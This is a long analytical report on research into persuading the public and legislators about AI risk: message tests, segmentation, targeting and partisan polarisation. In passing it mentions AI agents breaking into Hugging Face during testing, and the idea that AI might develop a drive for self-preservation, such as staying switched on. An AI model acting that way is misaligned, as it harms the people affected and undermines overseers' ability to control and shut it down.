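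If a message appears 3,500 times and people pick it as best 1,100 times and as worst 700 times, its score is (1,100 − 700)/3,500, or about +0.11. A message scores zero if people pick it as best and worst equally often, or if they never pick it as either.

When people rate messages from 1 to 5, many give nearly everything a 4, and some rate more generously than others. MaxDiff avoids these problems by forcing people to choose between messages, so they can't rate every message highly.

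Of the six themes, messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well. People were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as worst than as best, and existential risk had the lowest average. The abstract's claim that existential risk came last "across all demographics" is overstated. It ranked last or second-last for most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

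### What last place means

A MaxDiff score only compares a message with the others in the test. Every round produces one best and one worst, so the positive and negative points cancel out and the 18 scores average zero. This would happen whether all 18 messages were excellent or useless, and some theme would have to come last either way.

The invented figures below show two situations that could produce the same ranking. Each figure is the share of people who would sign a petition.

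| What people read | Situation A | Situation B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 10% |
| A message about jobs | 20% | 12% |
| A message about extinction | 17% | 9% |

The jobs message beats the extinction message by 3 points in both situations. The extinction message is well worth using in situation A, where it adds 7 points, but does slight harm in situation B. Seismic's test didn't include a group that read no message, so a campaign can't tell from the results which situation it is in.

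The test also did not measure whether people acted. Participants only judged which message was most compelling. MaxDiff makes these judgements easier to compare, but they are still as poor a guide to what works as other ratings of persuasiveness. Averages can also hide a small number of people who respond strongly. A campaign might prefer a message that persuades one person in a hundred to volunteer every weekend to one that ten in a hundred find mildly more compelling. Trippenbach and colleagues note that warnings of mortal danger moved people in the AI safety community to act, but consider those people unusual.

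A bigger weakness than the number of participants is that only three of the 18 messages were about extinction, a small sample of what a campaign could say about it. The ranking of the 18 messages is fairly solid. Each was shown about 3,500 times, so the typical chance error in a score is roughly 0.01 to 0.02, depending on how consistently each person chose. But one message can change a theme's average. In the mental health theme, a message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real scored so badly that it pulled the average below zero. Without it, the average was zero. Three better sentences about extinction might also have raised that theme's average.

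Extinction may be at a particular disadvantage in short messages. People already know what losing a job means, so one sentence is enough to bring it to mind, but the argument that AI could cause extinction has several unfamiliar steps that don't fit in a sentence. Seismic's result is therefore good evidence about slogans, but weaker evidence about videos or conversations long enough to explain the argument.

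Worry about jobs, the winning theme, can fail to lead to political action, just as worry about extinction can. In Seismic's focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, and found widespread pessimism about AI's effect on jobs and substantial demand for government action. Yet they began their study because AI had not become a strongly polarising political issue in advanced democracies, although earlier technologies had often caused political conflict.

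### Three proposed causes

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why extinction might be a weak theme. First, people avoid thinking about death, and according to terror management theory, reminders of mortality make them defend their existing worldview and reject the message. Second, people have an exponential growth bias, a tendency to underestimate anything that keeps multiplying. Those who think AI will improve at a steady pace will find a sudden takeover unrealistic. Third, because of the self-reference effect, people remember and engage with information better when they can relate it to their own lives, which is hard to do with an AI takeover because nobody has lived through one.

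Participants did not report thoughts of death, estimate growth rates or say how closely a message related to their lives, so the test measured none of these possible causes. The paper acknowledges that it infers them from research in other fields and has no direct experimental evidence that they apply to AI.

Some of the paper's results fit the first cause badly. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also bring death to mind, but they did better than messages about inequality. The paper's main example of a story that caught the public's attention is the suicide of a teenager who had confided in a chatbot. In Many Labs 4, a project that published its results in 2022, 21 laboratories also repeated one of terror management theory's classic experiments and failed to reproduce its effect.

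Doubt may not have been the main obstacle for the extinction messages, though exponential growth bias could explain why people doubt that the danger is near. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a survey that YouGov conducted for Yahoo News in October 2025, the same month as Seismic's test. Of 1,770 American adults, 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% thought it somewhat or very likely that people would lose control of it. Many participants in Seismic's test probably believed the extinction messages and still preferred the others.

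The lack of personal reference is the explanation that best fits the results, since jobs and children are parts of ordinary life. But people without children ranked the messages about children second, so a topic does not have to concern the listener's own household. Trippenbach and colleagues discuss an apparent exception, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which affected public opinion about nuclear war. They argue that nuclear war was less abstract because audiences knew about Hiroshima and many remembered bombed cities. On that view, a precedent can make a catastrophe easier to take seriously, which fits the Engagious groups' reaction to the break-in at Hugging Face.

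A simpler explanation is that people did not know what they could do. A parent can ask a school or a legislator to restrict chatbots for children, but a message about extinction seldom suggests an obvious next step. Researchers could test this by adding the same specific request, such as a call to support a named bill, to half of the messages on every theme. If the request raised the score for extinction messages much more than for jobs messages, helplessness would be part of the reason extinction scored low. To test the death-avoidance explanation, they could compare a message about AI killing everyone with one about AI permanently taking control while everyone survives.

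### The Social Change Lab trial

Social Change Lab planned to measure action more directly, through experiments on different harms with outcomes that included signing a petition and joining a campaigning group. Its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, described a "mobilization gap", in which majorities worry about AI and support regulation but few people take part in campaigns. The main risk it identified was that messages might work in a survey but not outside it.

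In March 2026, the researchers tested 11 arguments on 3,467 adults in Britain, including environmental damage, job losses, biased algorithms, surveillance and human extinction. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab described the results in *The Data Center Fight Is Going Global* (Rogers, Levin and Eubanks, 2026), an article about protests against data centres that ZNetwork republished. Environmental damage was most strongly linked to willingness to act. Job losses, the harm people most often mention unprompted, ranked much lower, and extinction ranked last.

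The article ranks the topics but doesn't give their scores. A second-hand account in a forum post puts environmental harms at 100 on an index of willingness to act, job losses at 58, harm to relationships at 38 and extinction at 14. These numbers may be unreliable, because the same post repeats the doubtful claim that fear of losing control of AI has collapsed.

Even if the scores are right, they are easy to misread. A score of 100 cannot mean that everyone who read about the environment was willing to act, so 14 should not be read as 14% of people either. Most likely the researchers set the strongest argument at 100 and scaled the others to match. Suppose, for illustration, that zero stands for people who read no argument. Two very different sets of results would then give extinction a score of 14:

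| Willing to act | Large effects | Small effects |
|---|---|---|
| No argument | 10% | 30.5% |
| Environment (index 100) | 45% | 34% |
| Extinction (index 14) | 15% | 31% |

A campaign that chose extinction over the environment would lose 30 willing people in every hundred in the first case and three in the second. The index can't distinguish the two cases, and neither account defines it.

The sample size also limits the ranking. If each person read one argument, about 315 people read each, enough to reliably detect a difference of about 11 percentage points on a yes-or-no question. The trial could have detected a big gap between the top and bottom arguments, but the order of arguments with similar scores could easily change in a second trial.

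Participants could also sign a real petition for AI regulation, and more than a quarter did, according to the forum post. Signing takes a little effort and is a public commitment, so it is better evidence than a promise. But the overall share does not show which argument produced the signatures, or how many people would have signed without reading anything. To learn that, a campaign would need the share of signers for each argument and for a control group.

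#### Anger

Anger was the emotion most strongly associated with action, ahead of fear and anxiety. Social Change Lab had already named anger as the most obvious ingredient of a movement in its opinion piece in Waging Nonviolence (June 2025). According to the forum post, people were also more willing to act when they thought a harm was happening now and when they were concerned for others.

This is only a correlation, like the link between fear and support for regulation in Roniger's study, because the researchers randomly assigned arguments, not emotions. Experimenters could learn more by writing two versions of one argument, one that names somebody responsible and one that does not, and showing each version to a random half of a sample.

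Messages about extinction could also provoke anger. A text about an uncontrollable machine gives readers nobody to blame, but they can blame executives who warn of extinction while racing to build the technology. Jacob Coxon's resignation post in September 2026 was closer to the second kind of message. SmarterArticles reports that Coxon accused OpenAI and Anthropic of failing to act responsibly. If anger causes people to act, such a message should move more of them than the extinction argument in the trial did.

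### Where the two tests agree

| | Seismic | Social Change Lab |
|---|---|---|
| Place and date | United States, October 2025 | Britain, March 2026 |
| People | 1,063 | 3,467 |
| What was measured | Choices among short messages | Willingness to act after reading |
| First place | Jobs | Environmental damage |
| Jobs | First of 6 | Much lower than first |
| Extinction | Last of 6 | Last of 11 |

Extinction came last in two countries, using two methods and two different lists of alternative topics. This is reasonably strong evidence that most people find extinction less motivating than at least some nearer harms when they read about it in a survey.

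The tests give much less guidance on what to use instead. Seismic did not include the environment, which was the top theme in the British trial. According to the forum post, the British trial did not cover children's relationships with AI companions, which are close to Seismic's second-placed theme. Jobs came top in one test and well down in the other, which could reflect the different countries or the different measures. People may pick jobs as the most compelling topic and then conclude that they should retrain, as in Seismic's focus groups.

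Evidence from outside surveys also suggests that the environment moves more people to act. Rogers and colleagues report that residents sent more than 96,000 emails to Seattle's city council before it adopted a moratorium on data centres, and that over 500 organisations from 47 states had joined a coalition against them. By comparison, a march in London in February 2026 that PauseAI helped to organise drew hundreds of people. Opposition to data centres also appears in polling. Gallup found that 71% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, and 53% opposed a nuclear power plant.

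The campaigns behind these numbers differ in more than topic. A data centre needs a planning application, a water permit and a vote by named councillors, so opponents know whom to email and by when. If extinction campaigners had a local vote to influence, they might also get a larger turnout. The article is also advocacy, urging climate organisers and their funders to campaign against data centres.

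### Whether extinction crowds out other concerns

Unlike Seismic's, Zoyab's objection to talk of an AI apocalypse rests on the assumption that public attention is limited, so the more people worry about extinction, the less they will worry about biased algorithms or lost jobs. In three experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested this assumption with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned participants to read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, then measured their concern about various risks.

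Headlines about catastrophe raised concern about catastrophe but did not lower concern about present harms. Participants were still much more worried about present harms than about catastrophe. In the university's announcement, Huber quotes Gilardi as saying that public debate should not be "either-or".

The experiments were large enough to detect a big distraction effect, but they could have missed a small one. If each had about 3,600 participants in three or four groups, it could reliably detect a shift of 6 or 7 percentage points on a yes-or-no question. The result also concerns only what people say immediately after reading a few headlines. Legislative time is limited, so a parliament that spends a month on a bill about superhuman AI has a month less for a bill about biased hiring software, even if its members are very worried about both.

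The result gives campaigners one less reason to avoid mentioning extinction, but it doesn't show that mentioning it gets anyone to act. The result does show that extinction headlines have an effect, which Seismic's ranking could not establish. A topic can raise concern compared with other headlines and still rank last when people choose what would move them to act.

### Whether support carries over

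Campaigns about jobs or children help prevent extinction only if the support they win leads to rules on frontier AI, the most capable systems. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that it can, comparing AI with the environment, where separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy eventually combined into one political agenda. They suggest that a campaign about chatbots and suicide could lead to safety testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. Governments could later use the same institutions for catastrophic risks.

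The paper acknowledges that this might not happen. It calls the environmental comparison a heuristic, not a prediction, and warns that campaigns could end in age limits for chatbots or symbolic bans that calm the public without building any capacity to govern AI. Social Change Lab made a related complaint in its 2025 opinion piece, that past victories over particular AI harms had remained "disparate and localized" and had not dealt with the larger risks.

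The data centre campaigns allow a rough check. In 2021 Meta proposed a 200-megawatt data centre outside the Dutch town of Zeewolde. The council approved it that December, but protesters kept campaigning, the Dutch Senate blocked the sale of state land that Meta needed, and the company dropped the plan in July 2022. The Netherlands then restricted data centres above 70 megawatts to two sites. Local anger did carry over into national law, but the law limited where companies could build large data centres and did not regulate how they train AI.

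In Uruguay, campaigners discovered that a planned Google data centre would use 2 million gallons of drinking water a day. Google reduced the project's size, agreed not to use water for cooling, and went ahead. This was a success for people who wanted to protect the water supply, but at most a small gain for anyone who had joined the campaign to slow down AI, because Google had met the objection without changing its AI systems. Companies could respond to concerns about other nearer harms in the same way, by paying to retrain workers or building a chatbot with parental controls.

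Even rules with the right name may fail to address the danger. Testing a chatbot before release can show whether it gives harmful advice to teenagers. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so while OpenAI was testing them, so a law that applied only at release would have applied too late to prevent the break-in. A campaign about children would have no particular reason to ask for rules on what companies do inside their laboratories.

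But the support Engagious found in July for government tests of AI systems did not depend on fear of catastrophe, so some rules on frontier AI can win approval without the extinction argument. It is less clear that people would fight for those rules once a company had dealt with the problem that worried them.

An experiment could test whether reading about jobs leads people to support stopping dangerous AI systems or only to want help with jobs. Researchers would randomly assign people to read about jobs, extinction, both or neither, then ask whether they support giving a regulator the power to stop the training of a dangerous system. Half of each group would then read that the companies have agreed to pay for retraining, and everyone would answer again. If support fell sharply among those who had read only about jobs, they mainly wanted help with jobs. Neither Seismic nor Social Change Lab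 reports such a test.

#### The charge of bait and switch

Critics can also accuse campaigners of dishonesty for talking about jobs when their real concern is extinction. The charge is fair if a group collects signatures on a petition about jobs and then presents them to ministers as support for halting the development of superhuman AI, but not if the group cares about both issues and says so. Most people who worry about extinction also want to keep chatbots from harming children, and a campaign has to choose which issue to raise first.

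The motive would also be hard to hide, because Seismic's strategy is in a public paper that any company lobbyist can quote. Trippenbach and colleagues warn that the industry might portray concern about AI as a moral panic. Campaigners could protect themselves by linking the topics openly. For example, they could say that a company that can't keep its chatbot from encouraging a suicidal teenager should not be trusted to control something far more powerful. The paper recommends presenting each harm as evidence of a wider failure to govern AI, and doing so in the first message would answer most of the charge.

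People who lead with extinction can also hide their motives. For example, a campaigner might join a protest about data centres' water use because fewer data centres would slow AI progress, but speak only about water. Whether audiences mind is an open question that a message test could answer. Two groups would read the same text about jobs, with a sentence added for one group explaining that the organisation's main worry is extinction. Both groups would then rate how far they trust the organisation.

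### Whether autumn 2026 changes the picture

Both tests took place before the break-in at Hugging Face and the warnings from Coxon and Hubinger. These events supply things that extinction messages used to lack. The break-in is a real incident speakers can describe, Coxon gave people someone to be angry with, and Hubinger spoke of the next ten years, which fall within most people's working lives.

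But the ranking would probably not change just because more people believed AI was likely to destroy humanity. Extinction came last in Seismic's test in the same month that YouGov found most Americans already believed this.

Heavy coverage also does not show which topic moves people to act. Trippenbach and colleagues had already accepted that bold warnings attract attention, but predicted that most people would then dismiss them. SmarterArticles describes a similar response to Hubinger's warning, in which readers took in the news and within the hour asked a chatbot to draft an email. But this is an essayist's sketch, and people who use chatbots may still want strict rules for the companies that make them.

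Concern about nearer harms has also changed since then. In October 2026, about twice as many Americans saw a high risk to jobs as saw a high risk of extinction. MaxDiff compares topics with one another, so extinction could become much more motivating and still rank last if jobs also became more motivating. Repeating the October 2025 test with the same 18 messages would show whether the order has changed. Adding a control group and a real petition would show whether messages about extinction now get people to act, regardless of their rank.

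## How responses differ between audiences

A campaign that wants to adapt its message to its audience needs to know who is already worried about AI and whose views the message changes most. An ordinary poll can identify who is worried. To find out whose views change most, the campaign needs a randomised test that compares the message's readers with a control group within each part of the public. In the invented figures below, the two methods identify different people.

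| Share concerned about AI | Women over 55 | Men under 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Control group | 78% | 45% |
| After reading the message | 80% | 55% |
| Effect of the message | 2 points | 10 points |

A campaign would raise concern more among the younger men, but it might still collect more signatures from the older women, most of whom are already worried and may only need to be asked.

Most published breakdowns contain only the kind of information in the top row. *The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026) reports that 25% of men and 13% of women in Britain are excited about AI, and that concern rises from 63% of people aged 18 to 24 to 78% of those aged 55 and over. A campaigner can't tell from those figures whether a warning would work better on women than on men.

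### Seismic's twenty segments

Some researchers group people by their attitudes, because age and sex are crude guides to what people think. In June 2025 Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. For fifteen of the questions, people placed themselves on a scale between two opposite statements.

Answers to such questions overlap. Someone who expects AI to harm the economy probably also expects it to destroy jobs, and if five questions cover one subject, a grouping based on raw answers will count that subject five times. To avoid this, Trippenbach and colleagues used principal component analysis, which replaces the fifteen answers with new scores, each a weighted sum of the old ones. The first score captures as much of the variation between people as possible, and each later score captures as much as possible of what is left. The first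 three captured 49% of the variation, compared with the roughly 20% they would have captured if the answers had been unrelated. The answers are therefore correlated, but the three scores still miss about half of the variation between people.

The researchers then fitted a Gaussian mixture model to the scores. The model treats the public as a set of overlapping clouds of people, each dense in the middle and thinner towards the edges. A computer starts with a guess at the clouds, works out how likely each person is to belong to each one, adjusts the clouds to fit, and repeats this until the fit stops improving. The likelihood of belonging follows from this formula:

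probability of belonging to a segment = (segment's size × person's fit) / (sum of size × fit over all segments)

Here "fit" means how common the person's combination of scores is within the segment. Suppose one segment contains 6% of the public and another 4%, and a person's scores are 1.5 times as common in the smaller one. Multiplying size by fit gives the same result for both (6 × 1 = 4 × 1.5), so the person is equally likely to belong to either. Seismic assigned everyone to their most likely segment, so borderline cases like this count as full members of one segment.

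Seismic chose twenty segments using the Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises each extra parameter. Twenty is a sensible number for describing the data, but not necessarily the number of distinct kinds of people, because the model may use two or three bell-shaped clusters to describe one lopsided group.

The researchers picked five of the twenty groups, each more willing to take civic action and either more concerned about some aspect of AI or in jobs more exposed to it. Their paper concentrates on two. Tech-Positive Urbanites, an estimated 20.2 million people, are highly educated, follow the news closely and protest far more than average. They use AI heavily and are more willing than most to let it manage their money or mentor their children, but they are very worried about their jobs. They are twice as likely as the average respondent to say that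 AI could soon do almost everything they do at work.

World Guardians, an estimated 31.2 million people, are wealthier, slightly older and socially progressive. They vote, sign petitions and watch television news. Few fear for their own jobs, but they are almost twice as likely as others to worry that AI will make life harder for future generations. 57% worry about AI making decisions in war, and 60% think there is too little regulation, the highest share in any segment. Together the two segments make up roughly a tenth of adults in the five countries.

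Trippenbach and colleagues call these the easiest segments to mobilise because their members already vote, protest and sign petitions more than other people. That is a good reason to approach them, but it doesn't show that any particular message influences them. The test of 18 messages used a separate American sample four months later. The paper breaks down its results by age, vote and other personal characteristics, but not by segment, so a campaign can't tell whether a message about jobs works better with Tech-Positive Urbanites than with anyone else.

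### Whether the same segments would reappear

A different sample might produce different segments, and the paper does not report a retest. The five segments were chosen from twenty, so regression to the mean would probably make them look more ordinary in a new survey.

Seismic could use its existing data to check whether the segments are stable. It would randomly split its roughly 10,000 respondents into two halves, run the whole procedure on each half, and use both sets of segments to classify the same people. If the segments are stable, the two sets will mostly group the same people together.

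Stone's research group, Diffusion, has come closer to a retest. It surveyed 2,911 British adults (2,774 after weighting) in November and December 2025 and grouped them using latent class analysis, another way to find people with similar patterns of answers. The resulting "mindsets" closely matched those in an earlier Californian study. But Stone kept the Californian structure and split one group, the Disengaged, in two, partly because the result was easier to interpret. The resemblance is therefore weaker evidence than if someone unaware of the Californian results had found the same groups.

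| Mindset | Share of adults | Outlook on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Disengaged Traditionalists | 24.1% | 83% concerned, though only 31% have used it |
| Alarmed Populists | 19.5% | 97% concerned; 3% trust the government to control AI |
| Market Optimists | 16.3% | 58% excited; heavy users, mostly men |
| Pragmatic Sceptics | 16.3% | 81% concerned; highly educated heavy users |
| Hopeful Regulators | 12.8% | 42% excited and 46% concerned; want regulation |
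| Uncertain Middle | 11.1% | 24% don't know whether they are excited or concerned |

Stone reports that the mindsets predict views on AI policy better than any single demographic trait. This result is less impressive because Diffusion built the mindsets from people's concern, excitement and trust about AI. Alarmed Populists, for example, are defined partly by their concern.

### How the mindsets rated five messages

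Everyone in Diffusion's survey listened to five recorded messages in random order. As each message played, they moved a slider between 0 and 100, starting at 50, to show how persuasive it was, and they gave a considered rating afterwards. Four of the messages called, respectively, for an independent regulator, payment for creators, a say for workers, and innovation under clear rules. The fifth, on "runaway risks", called for safeguards to keep AI under human control.

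The runaway-risk message had the lowest slider score at the end of the recording, 66.1. Hopeful Regulators gave it the highest score of any mindset, 67.9, while Alarmed Populists, Disengaged Traditionalists and the Uncertain Middle gave it lower scores. Stone concludes that the argument engages people who already follow the technology but fails to reach the rest. In a focus group, one participant compared it to the Y2K scare, and another said people could just pull the plug.

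In the considered ratings, however, Alarmed Populists gave the runaway-risk message 77, and the innovation message moved into last place overall. Alarmed Populists also gave at least 79 to the messages about creators, workers and a regulator, so the 77 doesn't show special enthusiasm for the runaway-risk message. The Uncertain Middle rated all five messages between 59.6 and 66. Because some groups rate everything higher than others do, a tester should compare each message with the others that the same group heard.

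The gap between groups can also depend on when researchers ask. Market Optimists and Alarmed Populists gave the innovation message almost the same slider score while it played, 65 and 64. Afterwards the optimists' rating rose to 75 and the populists' fell to 61, a gap that the slider scores alone would not have shown.

Slider scores are also hard to interpret when a message describes something bad, because the slider can't separate people's reaction to the message from their dislike of what it describes. Scores for the workers' message fell below 50 in two mindsets at the point where companies replace British workers with AI, and Stone read this as dislike of the prospect, not of the message. He read low scores for the runaway-risk message as a failure to engage people, but they could equally reflect dislike of the prospect. The scores are ratings of persuasiveness, and there was no control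 group to show whether anyone changed their mind.

In a comparison closer to what a campaign needs, Diffusion randomly assigned people a question about regulation that was neutral, mentioned dependence on the United States, or mentioned competition with China. Mentioning the United States raised support by 10 points nationally and 9 points in marginal seats, while mentioning China raised it by 2 points and 1 point. Marginal-seat voters seem to respond like everyone else, but the survey's special sample of them had only 400 people. If a third of them saw each version, the 95% margin of error on the 9 points is about 12 points, or somewhat less if the analysis used people's earlier answers. The true effect in those seats could therefore be zero or twice the national figure.

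### The arithmetic of subgroups

The difference between a message's effects on two groups is an interaction, like the one between tone and speaker. If the groups are the same size and *e* is the standard error of the average effect, each group's own effect has an error of √2 × *e*. Subtracting one from the other combines both errors:

error on the difference = √(2e² + 2e²) = 2e

A test needs four times as many people to detect a difference in effect between two groups as to detect an average effect of the same size, and sixteen times as many if the difference is half as large. If 3,200 people are enough to detect an average effect of 5 points, detecting a 2.5-point difference in effect between men and women takes 51,200.

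Small groups make this worse. When a researcher compares a group that makes up a share *s* of the sample with everyone else, the required sample grows by this factor:

factor = (average effect / difference between groups)² / (s × (1 − s))

| Group's share of the sample | Difference as large as the average effect | Difference half as large |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 times | 16 times |
| 11% (the Uncertain Middle) | 10 times | 41 times |
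| 4% (about the size of Tech-Positive Urbanites) | 26 times | 104 times |

Researchers can avoid much of this increase by recruiting extra members of the small group until it makes up half the sample, which brings the factor back down to 4 or 16. To do that, they need a way to recognise its members. For its focus groups, Diffusion used the few survey questions that best predicted which mindset a person belonged to.

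Running a subgroup analysis on too small a sample wastes effort and can produce misleading results. The statistician Andrew Gelman's blog post *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018) describes a study with an 80% chance of detecting its average effect, in which the difference between men and women is half as large as that effect. The study has only about a 10% chance of detecting the difference. The true difference is 0.7 standard errors, but an estimate has to reach 1.96 standard errors to count as significant, so any significant estimate in the right direction is at least 2.8 times the true difference. A campaign that wrote separate advertisements for men and women based on such a finding would probably gain less than it expected.

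### Whether targeting pays

Ben Tappin and colleagues measured what a campaign gains by showing different people different advertisements (MIT News, *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*). They first randomly assigned more than 23,000 people to a control group or to one of many video advertisements about an immigration bill or universal basic income. They used the results to train a computer model to predict which advertisement would work best on whom. They then tested the model's choices on more than 5,000 new people, some of whom saw the advertisement it chose, some the best advertisement overall, and some a random one.

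Choosing each person's advertisement by a single trait, such as party, was up to 70% more persuasive than showing everyone the best advertisement. Using up to four traits was no more persuasive than using one, possibly because each extra trait divides the sample into smaller groups whose responses are harder to estimate.

A 70% gain can still be small in absolute terms. If the best single advertisement changed the minds of 3 people in 100, targeted advertisements would change the minds of about 5. The gain also varied considerably between the two issues, and it was smaller in another experiment that simulated a less common kind of campaign. None of the AI risk tests described so far had close to 23,000 participants, so a group that wants to target its warnings would mostly be guessing which version works best for which audience.

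Language models make it easy to write a separate message for each person, but it is still hard to know what works. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* found that messages GPT-4 tailored to a person's politics and background were persuasive, but no more so than the best untargeted message. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* found that AI-written messages shifted attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and it also found no demonstrable advantage for tailored ones.

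Some evidence does favor tailoring messages. Four studies in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* found that people rated advertisements matched to their personalities as more persuasive. The effect was small, equivalent to about 2,500 extra people in every 100,000 rating an advertisement as persuasive. These studies again measured perceived persuasiveness rather than changes in attitudes. A small group would probably gain more from improving one message for everyone, then testing whether a second version is worth having for one large, easily identified audience.

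### AI experts as an audience

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* surveyed 111 people who work on AI, mostly academic researchers. They rated nine statements about AI safety before and after reading one of four randomly assigned texts, including a news article used as a control.

The experts' answers formed two clusters. Some experts saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that people can always turn off a misbehaving system and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. Others saw future AI as an agent that might develop a drive to preserve itself. The clusters overlapped, though. In the sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20% agreed with both.

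The survey's author, Severin Field, suggests that the texts may have had so little effect because people defend their existing worldviews. The study was too small to show that experts are unusually stubborn. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text, so on a yes-or-no question the study could detect only differences of roughly 43 percentage points or more between two texts. Safety researchers' average agreement that researchers should worry also started at 4.71 out of 5, which left little room for an increase. At the Harvard event, newcomers raised their estimates and self-described experts did not. This fits the idea that experts are harder to persuade, but the comparison involved only 25 people.

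Field's more useful finding may be how unfamiliar the arguments were. Sixty-three percent of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name. This is the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. People who knew the safety literature were also less likely to believe that anyone can simply turn AI off. Only 15% of those familiar with "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, believed this, compared with 41% of the rest.

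Field thinks this suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. Worried people may also be more likely to seek out the literature. The correlations between knowing the terms and holding these beliefs were weak, at 0.3 or less. A better test would teach a random half of a group of engineers what instrumental convergence means, then ask the whole group about the off switch.

British people who are familiar with AI hold different attitudes towards it. People with three different mindsets use AI at similarly high rates, but 27% of Market Optimists are concerned about it, compared with 81% of Pragmatic Sceptics. Stone argues from this, and from an index of AI literacy, that educating people will not change how worried they are. However, the report describes the index as a measure of demonstrated understanding, when it actually averages people's own ratings of their familiarity with AI.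 It therefore provides little evidence about whether learning how training sets a system's goals would change people's level of concern.

### When the difference is between parties

Party affiliation differs from other audience traits because passing a law usually requires votes from people who disagree about much else. A message can raise average support for a policy while turning one party against it, which may make the law less likely to pass.

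*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) examines American state legislatures, where early AI bills often won support from both parties. A survey of 129 legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 found similar levels of concern about social and ethical risks, at 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans. The parties differed more on formal government regulation, which 67% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans favoured. They also disagreed about particular uses of AI. For example, 51% of Democrats thought the risks of police use outweighed the benefits, compared with 18% of Republicans.

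The sample included only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, and about 2% of the legislators contacted replied. The 6-point gap in concern between the parties has a margin of error of about 16 points, so the survey does not show that they agreed. However, the gap over policing is too wide to be due to chance.

The researchers also followed bills in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado and identified four things that can set off a partisan fight: how a speaker defines the problem, which remedy the bill proposes, who speaks for the bill, and which existing policy area it falls into.

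A 2019 Idaho bill on algorithms that assess defendants before trial gained support after its sponsor redefined the problem. Supporters first argued that the algorithms could be racially biased, and met resistance. The Republican sponsor then stressed that nobody could see inside the "black box" and dropped a requirement to show that the tools were free of bias. The amended bill passed unanimously. In the AI Impacts polls, the black-boxes argument was among the least effective at raising people's estimates of extinction risk, so an argument that does little to change people's beliefs may still help hold a coalition together.

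In Illinois the remedy mattered more. Both parties supported a 2019 law that required employers to tell applicants when AI reviewed their video interviews. Two years later, Republicans opposed a proposal to make some employers report applicants' race, even though it had no enforcement provisions. The conservatives in Engagious' dial groups similarly disliked "more regulation" but accepted specific measures.

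In 2021, Colorado passed a law on AI in insurance pricing along party lines, after civil rights and consumer groups testified for it and insurers testified against it. Six academics testified for a 2022 bill restricting facial recognition, which won some Republican votes. The academics may have helped, but the two bills also dealt with different problems, industries and policy areas, so we can't tell how much the choice of speaker mattered. Jacobson and colleagues studied only bills that passed, all from before ChatGPT became widely known, and they warn that agreement on light rules may break down when stronger ones are proposed.

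#### Tracking the gap

A tester can measure whether a message divides the parties by comparing its effects on each:

change in the party gap = effect on Democrats − effect on Republicans

In the invented example below, both messages support the same law, and the sample contains equal numbers from each party.

| Support for the law | Control group | Message A | Message B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 70% | 74% | 83% |
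| Republicans | 60% | 64% | 57% |
| Average | 65% | 69% | 70% |
| Party gap | 10 points | 10 points | 26 points |

Message B does best on average support, but it widens the gap between the parties by 16 points and lowers support among Republicans. With 800 people from each party in each condition, a test could reliably detect a widening of about 10 points. It could easily miss a smaller one, so a result of "no significant polarisation" does not show that a message is safe. The campaign could decide in advance how much widening it will accept, perhaps 5 points, and use the message only if the whole margin of error falls below that limit.

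Repeating the test every few months would help separate the message's influence from that of politicians. Democrats are already more likely than Republicans to think AI is developing too fast, and that gap could grow whatever campaigners do. If the gap also grows in the control group, events outside the test are dividing people. If it is wider only among people who saw the message, campaigners can look for the cause by changing one part of the message at a time: the problem it describes, the remedy it proposes or the speaker.

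## Explaining the risk to legislators and their staff

People who explain AI risk to legislators rely mostly on notes from their meetings and counts of how many people acted afterwards. A campaign can test a message on thousands of voters, but the House of Commons has only 650 members, and few of them would fill in a questionnaire before and after a meeting.

García Martínez briefed more than 70 members of British legislatures for ControlAI between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, and judged that 80–85% of them were only somewhat familiar with AI. Their offices could rarely help them learn more, because an MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom deal mainly with constituents' problems, and some members of the House of Lords have none. Technology firms had often lobbied these legislators about the benefits of AI, and several of the legislators found it refreshing to hear about the risks.

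Legislators who support a campaign also have to explain why, in their own words, to constituents, colleagues and journalists. A dense technical case may persuade them in the meeting, but they may forget it by the next day, so García Martínez prefers a few memorable lines to a full explanation. But a legislator who can repeat those lines may be unable to answer the first follow-up question.

### What a polite answer is worth

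Parliamentarians and their staff are usually polite, and García Martínez warns that they will not tell a visitor that a briefing wasted their time. Their kind words are therefore little evidence that a briefing convinced them, as the invented figures below illustrate. Suppose that 30 of every 100 legislators leave a briefing convinced.

| Response | Convinced legislators who do this | Unconvinced legislators who do this | Share of those doing it who are convinced |
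|---|---|---|---|
| Calling the briefing useful | 95% | 90% | 31% |
| Signing a public statement | 60% | 5% | 84% |

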